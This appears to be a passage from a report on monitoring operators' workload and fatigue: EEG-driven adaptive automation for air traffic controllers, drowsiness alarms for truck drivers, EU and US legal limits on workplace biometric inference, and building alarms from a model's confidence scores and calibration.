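2. It compares this average with a threshold. Each controller has a personal threshold, which the software works out from two three-minute practice runs, one easy and one hard.
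3. If the average is above the threshold, the four changes appear on the radar screen.
4. The software goes on estimating workload with the changed screen, and restores the normal screen when the average falls below the threshold.

In the practice runs, the classifier distinguished easy from hard work with 75% accuracy, averaged over the controllers.

Controllers and human-factors specialists helped choose the 30-second averaging window as a compromise between a steady estimate and a quick one. Suppose the index jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when several aircraft arrive at once, and the threshold is 0.48, the average in the study. The 30-second average crosses the threshold after 14 seconds, so a shorter burst of work never triggers the aid. When the index drops back to 0.2, the aid stays on for another 16 seconds. These delays may be acceptable for a surge in traffic that lasts several minutes,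 but a 14-second delay is too long for an emergency like the Tempe crash, where less than six seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact.

Aricò and colleagues describe two ways to trigger aid without sensors on the body. The loop can respond to an event that designers expect to raise workload, such as the arrival of a tenth aircraft, or to a drop in the operator's performance. Triggering aid by events assumes that everyone finds the same events hard. Triggering it by performance requires a measurable action from the operator, and the aid comes only after that action has become slower or less accurate. Body signals avoid both problems but have the confounds and weak labels described in the previous section.

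### Faults of the loop and how to limit them

A loop with a single threshold can switch aid on and off repeatedly even when the traffic does not change. Suppose the threshold is 0.48, and a busy period gives an index of 0.55 without aid and 0.40 with it. The aid turns on because the index is above the threshold. The index then falls below the threshold, so the aid turns off, the index rises again, and the cycle repeats.

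The usual remedy is two thresholds, a higher one for switching the aid on and a lower one for switching it off. The gap between them has to be larger than the amount by which the aid lowers the index, which is 0.15 in this example. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30, the aid switches on at an index of 0.55 and stays on after the index drops to 0.40. It switches off only when the index falls below 0.30. Without the aid, the index would then rise to about 0.45, which is too low to switch the aid back on. Designers therefore have to measure how far the aid lowers the index before they set the thresholds. With a wide gap, some operators keep the aid for longer than they need it.

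A minimum dwell time also limits switching. If every change has to last at least two minutes, there can be no more than 30 changes an hour, however noisy the estimate is. But a wrong change also lasts at least two minutes. Designers can reduce this problem by applying the minimum only to withdrawing aid, so that the system still responds immediately to a new overload.

Changes of control can also take the operator by surprise. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, lists loss of mode awareness, in which the operator no longer knows what state the machine is in, among the recognised drawbacks of automation. Adaptive automation makes mode awareness harder to maintain because it changes state for reasons the operator cannot observe, such as the power of their own theta waves. An operator may try to do a task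 that the automation has just taken over, or neglect one that it has just returned. It helps to show in one fixed place who has each task, and to return a task only after the operator has acknowledged the handover.

Noticing and checking a change also takes effort. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's cognitive load rose when they worked with an autonomous robot. In a closed loop, the monitor would detect that extra load and might hand still more tasks to the automation, turning negative feedback into positive feedback. Making one small change at a time reduces this risk, as does briefly ignoring the load estimate after each change.

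The most serious fault is that the loop can remove operators from a task just when they are needed. Workload often rises because something unusual is happening, which is also when automation is most likely to fail. Zhou and Liao describe research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers found it less tiring than driving manually, but it may also make them less vigilant and more distracted. A safer rule is to let the automation take over routine side tasks and leave abnormal tasks to the operator. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, apply the same technology to this problem, using EEG to keep controllers involved while a highly automated system works.

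Letting the operator veto the software's actions helps with both surprise and removal from the task. The software can ask before it acts, or it can act and let the operator undo the change. Asking first adds a question at the busiest moment, and the software still needs a rule for when no answer comes. Undo is therefore better for changes to the display, but the software should ask before taking control of a vehicle or a valve. If the operator is drowsy, the software cannot treat silence as a refusal, because the operator may be asleep.

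Some designers go further and let operators switch all the aid on and off, which researchers call adaptable automation. Zhou and Liao object that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they judge their own performance and workload. If operators have a veto instead, the automatic estimate still prompts them, and the employer can use a record of vetoes to see when the estimate or the aid is poor.

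Designers also need a rule for lost signals. If an electrode comes loose while the aid is on, keeping the aid on and telling the operator is usually safer than treating the missing data as low workload.

### Whether aid works better when workload triggers it

Adaptive automation can do well in an experiment for reasons unrelated to the operator's state. The aid itself may be useful, and help just as much if always on. Frequent switching may also keep people alert. Comparing adaptive aid only with no aid cannot rule out either explanation.

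The trial by Aricò and colleagues has this limitation. It involved 12 students near the end of their three-year training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each student worked through two comparable 15-minute scenarios, which began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The loop was active in only one scenario, while in the other the software calculated the index but changed nothing.

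The loop switched the aid on more often in the hard part than in the easy part (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). With the aid, the students took less time over actions on the screen, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector or displaying its route (p = 0.045). The EEG index in the hard part was also lower with the aid than without it (p = 0.04). On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the students rated their workload lower with the aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues still count these ratings as confirmation.

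These results are fragile. The researchers ran seven tests on 12 people, and no result had a p-value below about 0.007, the threshold for significance under a strict correction for the number of tests. The performance index measured how quickly the students used the interface but not how well they kept aircraft apart. Part of the change in EEG could also come from the tidier screen, since alpha power towards the back of the head depends on what people are looking at.

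Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aid could push workload too low, but the trial did not test permanent aid. At least two of the four changes would probably help all the time. If a shrinking box catches a controller's attention faster than a blinking colour, there is little reason to show it only when the controller is overloaded.

Prinzel designed an experiment to test the other explanation, that the switching itself produces the benefit. He randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. Everyone had to keep a moving target centred while listening for odd tones, and control of the target alternated between the person and the computer. In the first group, each person's own EEG triggered the switches. The second group was a yoked control, in which each person got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, so both received the same amount of aid at the same points in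 the session. The third group got a random sequence.

People whose own EEG controlled the switching made smaller tracking errors and rated their workload lower than the other two groups did. Their brains also responded more strongly to the tones, which researchers often take as a sign of spare attention. Since the yoked group received the same aid, the benefit must have come from matching it to the person's state. This is stronger evidence about timing than the air traffic trial, but it comes from a laboratory hand-eye coordination task, whereas people supervising automation move much less and spend much more time waiting.

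Zhou and Liao mention similar findings from other tasks. In one experiment, aid timed to people's workload improved their targeting more than aid at random times did. In another, people supervising several uncrewed vehicles got help with recognising targets whenever their accuracy at spotting changes dropped below a threshold. They spotted more changes and reported a lower workload than when the help was always on. The second experiment needed no body sensors, only a task with right and wrong answers that software could score. An employer whose operators already do such a task could start with this method.

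Zhou and Liao propose a system for people who watch construction sites through cameras. Hazard-detection software would raise alerts more readily when the operator's EEG suggested they were likely to miss a hazard. Zhou and Liao prefer to track the operator's performance rather than workload, because assistance that lowers workload can also lower situation awareness.

They have tested one component, a neural network trained to recognise from about a second of EEG whether a worker is a high, medium or low performer. The analysis covered 70 construction workers, who each judged 120 photographs of building sites as hazardous or safe. Their average accuracy was between 59% and 66%, depending on the type of hazard, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers divided the workers into the three performance groups, and the network identified the right group 66% to 70% of the time across the three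 types of hazard. Guessing among three equal groups would give 33%.

The study did not change any alerts in response to workers' EEG, so it provides no evidence on whether such a system would prevent accidents. The classification result may also be inflated, because the paper does not mention separating the training and validation data by worker. If the same worker's recordings were in both, the network could have scored well just by recognising individual workers.

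The building-site proposal also conflicts with the air traffic design from Toulouse, because it would send more messages to an overloaded operator who is missing things, while the Toulouse system would send fewer. Both could be right in their own setting, since the Toulouse system reduces clutter on a crowded radar screen and the building-site system points out hazards that nobody may be looking at. But a supplier who offers "adaptive alerts" should be able to explain whether an overloaded operator will get more of them or fewer.

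### Drowsiness alarms in vehicles

The largest dataset from real work comes from drivers. Between 2011 and 2015, an Australian freight company fitted its trucks with cameras that tracked the driver's eyelids and head. Throughout, trained staff at a monitoring centre watched a three-second video of each detection to confirm events. In the first period, the system recorded silently. In the second, it also sounded a warning in the cab and vibrated the seat. In the third, the centre also told the company about each confirmed event, and the company could phone the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

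| Period | Trips with a fatigue event | Fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | 3.74% | 56 |
| Warning in the cab | 1.3% | 17.9 |
| Warning in the cab and call to the company | 0.18% | 1.3 |

A fatigue event was an eye closure lasting at least 1.5 seconds. After adjusting for hours driven and repeated trips by the same truck, events fell by 66% with the warning alone and by 94% with the company involved. Drivers heard a warning at every detection, including those that staff later rejected, while the company heard only about confirmed ones. This division is sensible because a mistaken phone call from a manager does more harm than a false seat vibration. The system also warned drivers whose heads dropped towards their laps, since they should look up whether they are asleep or using a phone.

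The share of trips with any event fell by about two thirds, even though a warning that sounds after the eyes have closed cannot prevent the first event of a trip. If the warnings caused this drop, drivers must have changed something earlier, perhaps by sleeping more before work or stopping sooner. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on whether employers leave drivers free to rest.

The company did not assign trucks to the three periods at random, and the researchers did not know which driver was in which truck. Only 16 trucks took part in the silent period, compared with 342 over the five years. Those 16 trucks showed reductions of 69% and 97%, so the growth of the fleet does not explain the result. Other changes in how the company managed its drivers might explain some of it. The camera's manufacturer, Seeing Machines, paid for the analysis and employed one of its authors and the staff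 who judged the videos.

A later randomised trial gives better evidence about the warnings themselves. It compared driving with and without alarms from two systems that monitor drivers' eyes. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, summarises the research, which was conducted by Monash University, Central Queensland University and the Institute for Breathing and Sleep. Fleets from Telstra, Martins Haulage and Hazeldene's Chicken took part, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*.

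With alarms from Guardian, also made by Seeing Machines, fatigue events fell by 55%, hard braking by 48% and hard cornering by 34%. With Optalert, critical drowsiness events fell by more than 50% and harsh braking by a similar amount. A car's ordinary lane-departure warning brought no improvement. NRMA gives no sample sizes, so the margin of error is unknown. But 55% is not far below the 66% in the trucking data, so most of the cab warning's effect in that data was probably real.

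The braking figures are especially useful because detecting hard braking doesn't require a view of the driver's eyes. The cameras count fatigue events, and a driver could lower that count by wearing sunglasses that hide the eyelids. But neither the trucking data nor NRMA's account includes crashes, which are too rare for most trials to compare, so a lasting reduction in accidents is still an inference.

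Drivers with Optalert alarms took more naps, and drivers with Guardian drank slightly more caffeine. A control room operator may not be able to nap unless someone can take over the desk. Without that relief, a drowsiness alarm will mostly lead operators to drink more coffee, so the control room needs to have someone available to take over when the alarm sounds.

The same research tested how well several devices detected impairment on a closed track. A near-crash was 27 times more likely in the five minutes after a single Guardian alarm than without one. Subaru's built-in system, Driver Focus, detected only about 10% of severe impairment events and had a false-alarm rate of 33%. NRMA does not define this rate, but it most likely means that one alarm in three was false. It cannot be the share of problem-free periods with an alarm, because the alarm would then sound more often in those periods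 than before near-crashes, and NRMA reports that a near-crash was 16 times more likely when the alarm sounded.

On that reading, a driver has good reason to take the Subaru alarm seriously but shouldn't feel safe when it is silent, since it misses nine severe events in ten. A third device, CardioWheel, was meant to measure the driver's heart signal through the steering wheel. It produced no heart-based fatigue alarms during the study because drivers kept moving their hands, which interrupted the signal. A device that produces no alarms also produces no false alarms, so buyers should ask about missed events and lost data as well.

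After using Guardian, drivers were less worried about privacy and found it less uncomfortable than they had expected, but also more of a hindrance. NRMA reports that drivers responded best when employers consulted them for longer, trained them separately on the device and explained its limits.

### Fatigue wearables and the shift plan

A fatigue alarm during work comes late, because the tired person is already driving or at the console. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes detection during work along with two earlier measures, fitness-for-duty tests before a shift and mathematical models that predict fatigue from work schedules. The earlier measures give an employer time to find a replacement or change the rota.

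The Australian track study tested fitness to drive with PVT WorkFit, a three-minute tablet test that measures sleepiness. It uses the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people react as quickly as they can to signals that appear at irregular intervals. Drivers who failed made about nine more lane deviations on the next drive and had up to 24 more near-crash events. The test measures performance directly and needs no sensor on the body, but it reflects only one moment, and an operator who passes at the start of a night shift may be struggling by four in the morning.

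Wearables can record how operators slept before they came on duty. In a 2026 press release, NHRC, the US Navy's health research centre, describes its Command Readiness, Endurance, and Watchstanding (CREW) system, which it developed with MIT Lincoln Laboratory after safety incidents led to recommendations on fatigue. Sailors wear commercial smart rings that record sleep and fatigue data, and the next version will add smartwatches. The system works without an internet connection and gives results to both sailors and their commanders, so commanders can see in near real time which sailors are at risk.

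This resembles the third period in the trucking data, when someone other than the driver could act. But NHRC reports no effect on accidents, errors or even hours of sleep, so CREW is so far evidence that the Navy can collect such data aboard ships, but not that doing so makes ships safer. A commander who learns that half the watch is exhausted also needs rested people to replace them. On a small crew, the useful response may be to postpone a demanding manoeuvre.

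Changing a rota takes weeks, which leaves time to check a reading against other evidence first. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, a 2026 study of hospital nurses, illustrates why this check matters. Consumer wearables gave higher stress scores to nurses who were younger, worked days, had a consistent schedule or took more steps. According to the study, the scores reflect bodily activation and should not be equated with the stress people feel.

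The link with steps suggests one reason, since walking raises the pulse whether or not the work is stressful, and day shifts may involve more walking. A hospital that took the scores at face value might move nurses from regular day shifts to rotating nights to protect them from stress. The authors recommend pairing the devices with established questionnaires in future research. A manager redrawing a rota could similarly supplement the scores by asking nurses how they are sleeping.

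## What the law and operators' consent allow

Whether EU law allows an employer to monitor staff depends less on the sensor than on what the software infers from it. The law allows a camera that detects drowsiness in truck drivers, but it generally bans an AI system that uses the same camera to detect anxiety in office staff. A hospital that used smartwatches to score its nurses' stress could break the law even if it never acted on the scores, so employers need to check the law before they fit any sensors.

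### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

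The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them. The Commission takes "workplace" to include cars and virtual workplaces, and the ban protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. It therefore covers a person who supervises driverless vehicles from a remote desk.

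The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The AI Act defines biometric data as data that technical processing extracts from a person's body or behaviour, and the European Commission includes EEG, heartbeats, eye movements, voice and typing patterns. This definition covers most of the signals researchers use to estimate workload. Software that estimates workload only from the number of tasks in an operator's queue falls outside the ban because it uses no biometric data.

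The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work also does not cover fatigue. Recital 18, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation, lists emotions such as anger, sadness and excitement, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer that installs a drowsiness camera therefore does not need the ban's safety exception.

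The boundary is less clear than the recital suggests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask whether fatigue is a purely physical state caused by lack of sleep or a symptom of depression, and whether software could lawfully detect it if it is linked to depression. An alarm that wakes a driver raises little difficulty, but a system that tracks an operator's tiredness for months and reports a worrying pattern comes much closer to detecting depression, which the Commission considers unlawful at work.

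The European Commission thinks the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions also covers inferring intentions, but *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the article mentions only emotions. This disagreement could matter for a monitor that predicts from eye movements whether an operator is about to take over from the automation.

### Where stress, boredom and workload fall

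| What the software infers from biometric data | Position under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drowsiness or fatigue | Outside the ban |
| Where the operator is looking | Outside the ban, unless the software also infers an emotion |
| Mental workload | Not addressed |
| Boredom | Unlawful, unless poor concentration creates a specific danger |
| Stress or anxiety | Unlawful, unless it creates a specific danger |
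| Burnout or depression | Unlawful |

The row on gaze relies on an example from education. The European Commission accepts software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not if it also infers anxiety. A camera that detects an operator looking at a phone should be lawful for the same reason.

In its guidelines, the Commission rejects general monitoring of stress levels at work, even on health or safety grounds. But it would let an employer measure boredom, or measure anxiety from stress levels, where high stress or poor concentration poses a specific danger, for example to people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. A chemical plant could therefore probably monitor the operators who control a hazardous process, but not its accounting staff. A bank could not use the exception for staff who check payments for fraud, because the Commission limits "safety" to protecting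 life and health, not property.

Nobody has settled whether stress is an emotion. Recital 18 doesn't list it among either the emotions or the physical states. A supplier might argue that its device measures a bodily reaction and doesn't infer a feeling. This argument is weak because the Commission discusses stress monitoring as something that would need the exception.

Workload is harder to classify. Mental effort is not an emotion in the ordinary sense, but a monitor that measures pulse and sweat may respond to worry as much as to effort. The Commission also suggests in a footnote that a product on sale may fall under the ban if it is capable of inferring emotions. Relabelling a stress monitor as a workload monitor is therefore unlikely to make it lawful. A supplier that has tested how its monitor responds to stress alone would be in a better position.

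The European Commission expects an employer that relies on the safety exception to have an explicit need for monitoring, judged by the danger rather than by what the employer would find useful, and to monitor only if a less intrusive method would not achieve the same purpose. Monitoring should be limited in time, scale and the people it covers. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand. The employer must also consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it, and may not reuse the data for other purposes, such as assessing performance. National laws and collective agreements can be stricter.

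Emotion recognition that passes these tests is still "high-risk" under the Act and must meet further duties on documentation, accuracy and oversight. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 place smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate in this category. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, places "purely physical states" such as fatigue outside the biometric part of the category.

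A fatigue monitor can also become high-risk if it is used to manage workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may qualify if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager makes the final decision. The Act also lists allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits as a high-risk use. Adaptive automation that takes tasks away from an operator because of their eye movements might fit that description, although the drafters probably had in mind software that assigns jobs to delivery riders.

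### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the amended text, sets out what the provider must enable the operator to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
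- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require confidence-based alarms or measurements of the operator's body or mental state. A confidence-based alarm could help a provider meet the duty on anomalies, but so could a clear display or good training. A supplier is wrong to claim that the Act obliges employers to monitor their operators' workload, and an employer cannot use Article 14 to justify collecting such data.

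The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also gave employers and providers more time by postponing the Act's high-risk rules. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions. Cars have their own EU safety rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

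Even when the article applies, an employer may find it hard to show compliance. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. An auditor can work through a checklist, which is cheap but may confirm only that a stop button exists, not that anyone would press it in time. Alternatively, researchers can have operators monitor the system for a set period and record whether they catch its errors, which is slow, expensive and hard to transfer to another workplace. Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

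The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives more practical advice in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a voluntary self-assessment issued in 2026 for those institutions. The checklist includes confidence scores on outputs, a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, but it doesn't mention sensors on the body.

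The checklist calls for an interface that avoids overload but does not mention alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts. The EDPS had said in its 2025 report that auditors should examine alert fatigue. If an operator misses a critical alert, the report recommends asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts before asking why the operator failed to act.

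### Health data and the weakness of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not the AI Act allows a monitor. It gives special protection to health data, which includes any personal data that reveals someone's physical or mental health. A heart recording may show an irregular rhythm, and a record of repeated drowsiness may point to a sleep disorder or medication. An employer should assume that both are health data, even if it only wants to know whether someone is awake.

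The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and a person must be able to refuse or withdraw it without being penalised. Operators who expect to lose shifts or a promotion if they refuse are not choosing freely. Data-protection authorities therefore rarely accept consent given to an employer, least of all for health data.

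Consent is also a poor basis for a safety measure, because it is valid only if operators can withdraw it, and any of them may then switch the monitor off halfway through a night shift. The European Commission nonetheless states in a footnote that emotion recognition at work will require consent under data-protection law. An employer that relied on this advice alone could collect signed consent forms that a court would disregard.

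Other exceptions suit monitoring better. The GDPR allows employers to use health data when they need it to meet obligations under employment law, provided that EU or national law or a collective agreement authorises this with suitable safeguards. It also allows occupational doctors, who are bound by professional secrecy, to use health data to assess whether someone is fit to work. The available exceptions vary by country because member states can set their own rules for employee data. Operators' agreement still helps in practice, because people who accept a device are less likely to cover its camera.

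Under either exception, the employer has to show that monitoring is necessary. Suppose air traffic controllers at one centre are overloaded between four and six in the afternoon. Traffic records show the peak, and a second controller on duty for those two hours would relieve the overload without sensors. The workload limits and cool-down periods in the EDPS checklist are also less intrusive than an EEG cap. Sensors are easier to justify for drowsiness, because an employer cannot tell from the number of tasks in a queue whether an operator is falling asleep.

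### How long to keep the data, and who sees it

The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for keeping monitoring data. Employers may keep the data only for as long as its purpose requires, and that time differs between the stages of processing. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 864,000 in an eight-hour shift, but a drowsiness alarm needs each image for a few seconds at most. One estimate a minute adds up to 480 per shift, and these may be useful until the shift ends. Employers have a reason to keep a short recording for longer only after a confirmed event or an accident.

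Managers also need less data than the system records. A shift leader has to know that an operator needs relief, but not the operator's pulse. The Australian trucking company received reports only of confirmed events, whereas the US Navy's CREW system gives commanders fatigue data on individual sailors. Commanders may need this data to plan a watch, but it leaves sailors little chance of keeping their fatigue private.

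Confidence-based alarms can produce records about operators even though they collect no bodily data. The EDPS recommends logging every override and measuring average reaction times. These records help an employer find a badly designed interface, but they can also show which operator reacts slowest. An employer that wants only to improve the interface can analyse reaction times for the whole group, without names.

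### How the United States differs

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. The nearest limit is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which allows employers to require a medical examination of current staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers must keep the results in a separate confidential file, but may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions on the person's work. An EEG recording could well count as a medical examination, but a camera that detects long eye closures is harder to classify.

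Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect certain biometric identifiers, including scans of face geometry. Truck drivers there have sued over cameras in their cabs. A company must publish a schedule for deleting the data, and must delete it once it has served the purpose it was collected for or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

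But the Illinois law expressly allows an employer to make this permission a condition of employment. In the EU, that condition would usually make the consent invalid. The Illinois law covers only the identifiers it lists, which do not include heart rate or brain waves. An Illinois employer could therefore need a signed form for a drowsiness camera that scans faces but not, under this law, for a chest strap that estimates stress from heart rate.

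### Operators' objections and the employers' case

Operators have good reason to fear that managers will use a safety device to discipline them. In the hypothetical shift used earlier, 47 of the 55 overload detections were false, so a manager who compared operators by their number of detections would mostly be comparing the detector's errors.

The classifier would make more errors for some operators than for others. Medication can slow the heart, and some people's eyelids naturally sit low. If the classifier correctly cleared 80% of normal minutes for one operator instead of 90%, that person would have 94 false detections in the same shift and would appear overloaded almost twice as often as a colleague with the same workload. Personal baselines reduce this problem, and so does a right to have a doctor or an independent specialist review the readings.

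Decisions about fitness for duty raise the same problem with more at stake. The GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, so an employer should not let a score alone remove someone from work. But having a manager review the score may change little. The EDPS cites an audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. A manager reading a fatigue score is also supervising an automated system, and is just as prone to automation bias. A short reaction test or a conversation with the operator would give the manager other evidence.

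Operators also worry about blame after an accident, and the Tempe operator's criminal sentence shows why. Records of her gaze were central to explaining the crash, and no privacy rule should have kept them from investigators. Monitoring data can also help operators, for example by showing that someone had been overloaded for an hour and that nobody responded. The EDPS recommends analysing root causes after failures and giving operators the right to halt the system without reprisal. For that right to be credible, employers would have to agree in advance who may use the recordings and for what.

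The evidence on whether people accept monitoring is mixed. The Australian drivers who tried Guardian became less worried about privacy but found the device more of a hindrance than expected. They had a drowsiness alarm, so their experience is weak evidence of how operators would react to having their stress scored. The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may itself increase stress at work.

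Employers can argue that an operator who falls asleep puts other people at risk. EU law makes employers responsible for safety at work, and US rules forbid trucking companies from letting drivers continue when fatigue has impaired their alertness. An employer that relies on operators to report their own tiredness will miss some dangerous cases. Keeping the data from the employer also has a drawback, since fatigue events in the Australian trucks were least frequent when the company was told about them and could act.

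That is a strong argument for drowsiness alarms in jobs where a lapse could kill someone, and for alerting someone who can send relief. It is much weaker for stress scores, which are less accurate and have no comparable record of preventing harm. The argument also depends on how operators are treated after an alarm, because drivers who lose a day's pay whenever the company hears about one will soon start wearing sunglasses to hide their eyes from the monitor.

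## Deriving an alarm from a model's confidence

A confidence-based alarm uses a signal from the automation, so it avoids most of the legal problems of taking physiological measurements from an operator. Developers can get the confidence score in several ways, and each misses certain errors.

### Where a confidence score comes from

| Source | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Extra computation |
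|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Close calls between known classes | Unfamiliar inputs | Almost none |
| Disagreement among several models | Cases where the training data allow different answers | Mistakes the models share | A full run for each extra model, plus training |
| Conformal prediction sets | Cases with several plausible labels | Cases unlike the labelled sample | Almost none, once someone has labelled a sample |
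| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Errors on familiar-looking inputs | A comparison with stored examples |
| Stated confidence (language models) | Questions the model can recognise as hard | Fluent, plausible mistakes | A few more words of output |
| Agreement among repeated answers (language models) | Answers that change from run to run | Mistakes repeated in every run | A full run for each extra answer |

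A classifier calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The usual confidence score is the largest probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier trained only on vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians divides all the probability among those three classes even when the camera is pointing at a deer.

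Developers can also train several models from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a variant that compares versions saved while training a single model. This saves training time, but every version still has to run on every input.

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels. To make the set contain the right label at least 90% of the time, a developer could take 99 labelled cases and calculate, for each, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label. The 90th smallest of these values is the cut-off. If it is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An output of pedestrian 0.50, bicycle 0.35, vehicle 0.10 and other 0.05 gives the set "pedestrian or bicycle", and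 the alarm can sound whenever a set has more than one label. The 90% is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. *SAFE* (2025) uses the same method to set an alarm threshold on a score for how likely a robot is to fail its task, and a person can take over when the score crosses the threshold.

Developers measure an input's distance from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the training inputs. This detects unfamiliar inputs directly, but a model can handle many of them correctly. The robot monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore sounds an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are highly uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs.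 That version warned earlier and caught more failures, which may be worth the extra false alarms if a failure could injure someone.

A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to the token (word or word fragment) it chooses, the confidence it states in words or numbers, or the agreement among its repeated answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared all three on six open-weight models that decided whether to flag content as harmful. Token probability distinguished right from wrong decisions best in every model. Agreement among five repeated answers distinguished them less well, although it takes about five times as much computation. Some suppliers hide token probabilities, as OpenAI did for one of Hu's reference models, so their customers may have to rely on stated confidence.

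### Calibration and how to correct it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its success rates. To check this, developers sort labelled outputs into bins by score and compare the scores in each bin with the bin's success rate. The table shows 1,000 outputs from a hypothetical model.

| Average confidence in the bin | Outputs | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50% | 0.05 |
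| 0.65 | 100 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 85% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (outputs in the bin ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

The expected calibration error here is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.115. The model is overconfident in every bin. An operator who trusted its scores would expect 20 errors among the 400 outputs it scored at 0.95, but there are 60.

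The ECE depends on how many bins the analyst uses, and bins with few outputs show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. The ECE can also hide large differences between types of case. One of Hu's models, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful content and 0.730 on harmless content, most of which it wrongly flagged.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) traces the finding of overconfidence to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which found that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. But Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can assess their own uncertainty, and Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence sometimes outperforms token probabilities. Hu's results partly agree. In all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

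The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. Developers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled outputs. Dividing the logits of 2 and 0 by 4 lowers the larger probability from 0.88 to 0.62 without changing which class wins. The divisors for Hu's models were between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes two alternatives. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin, so a score of 0.95 in the table would become 0.85. Isotonic regression fits a rising step curve.

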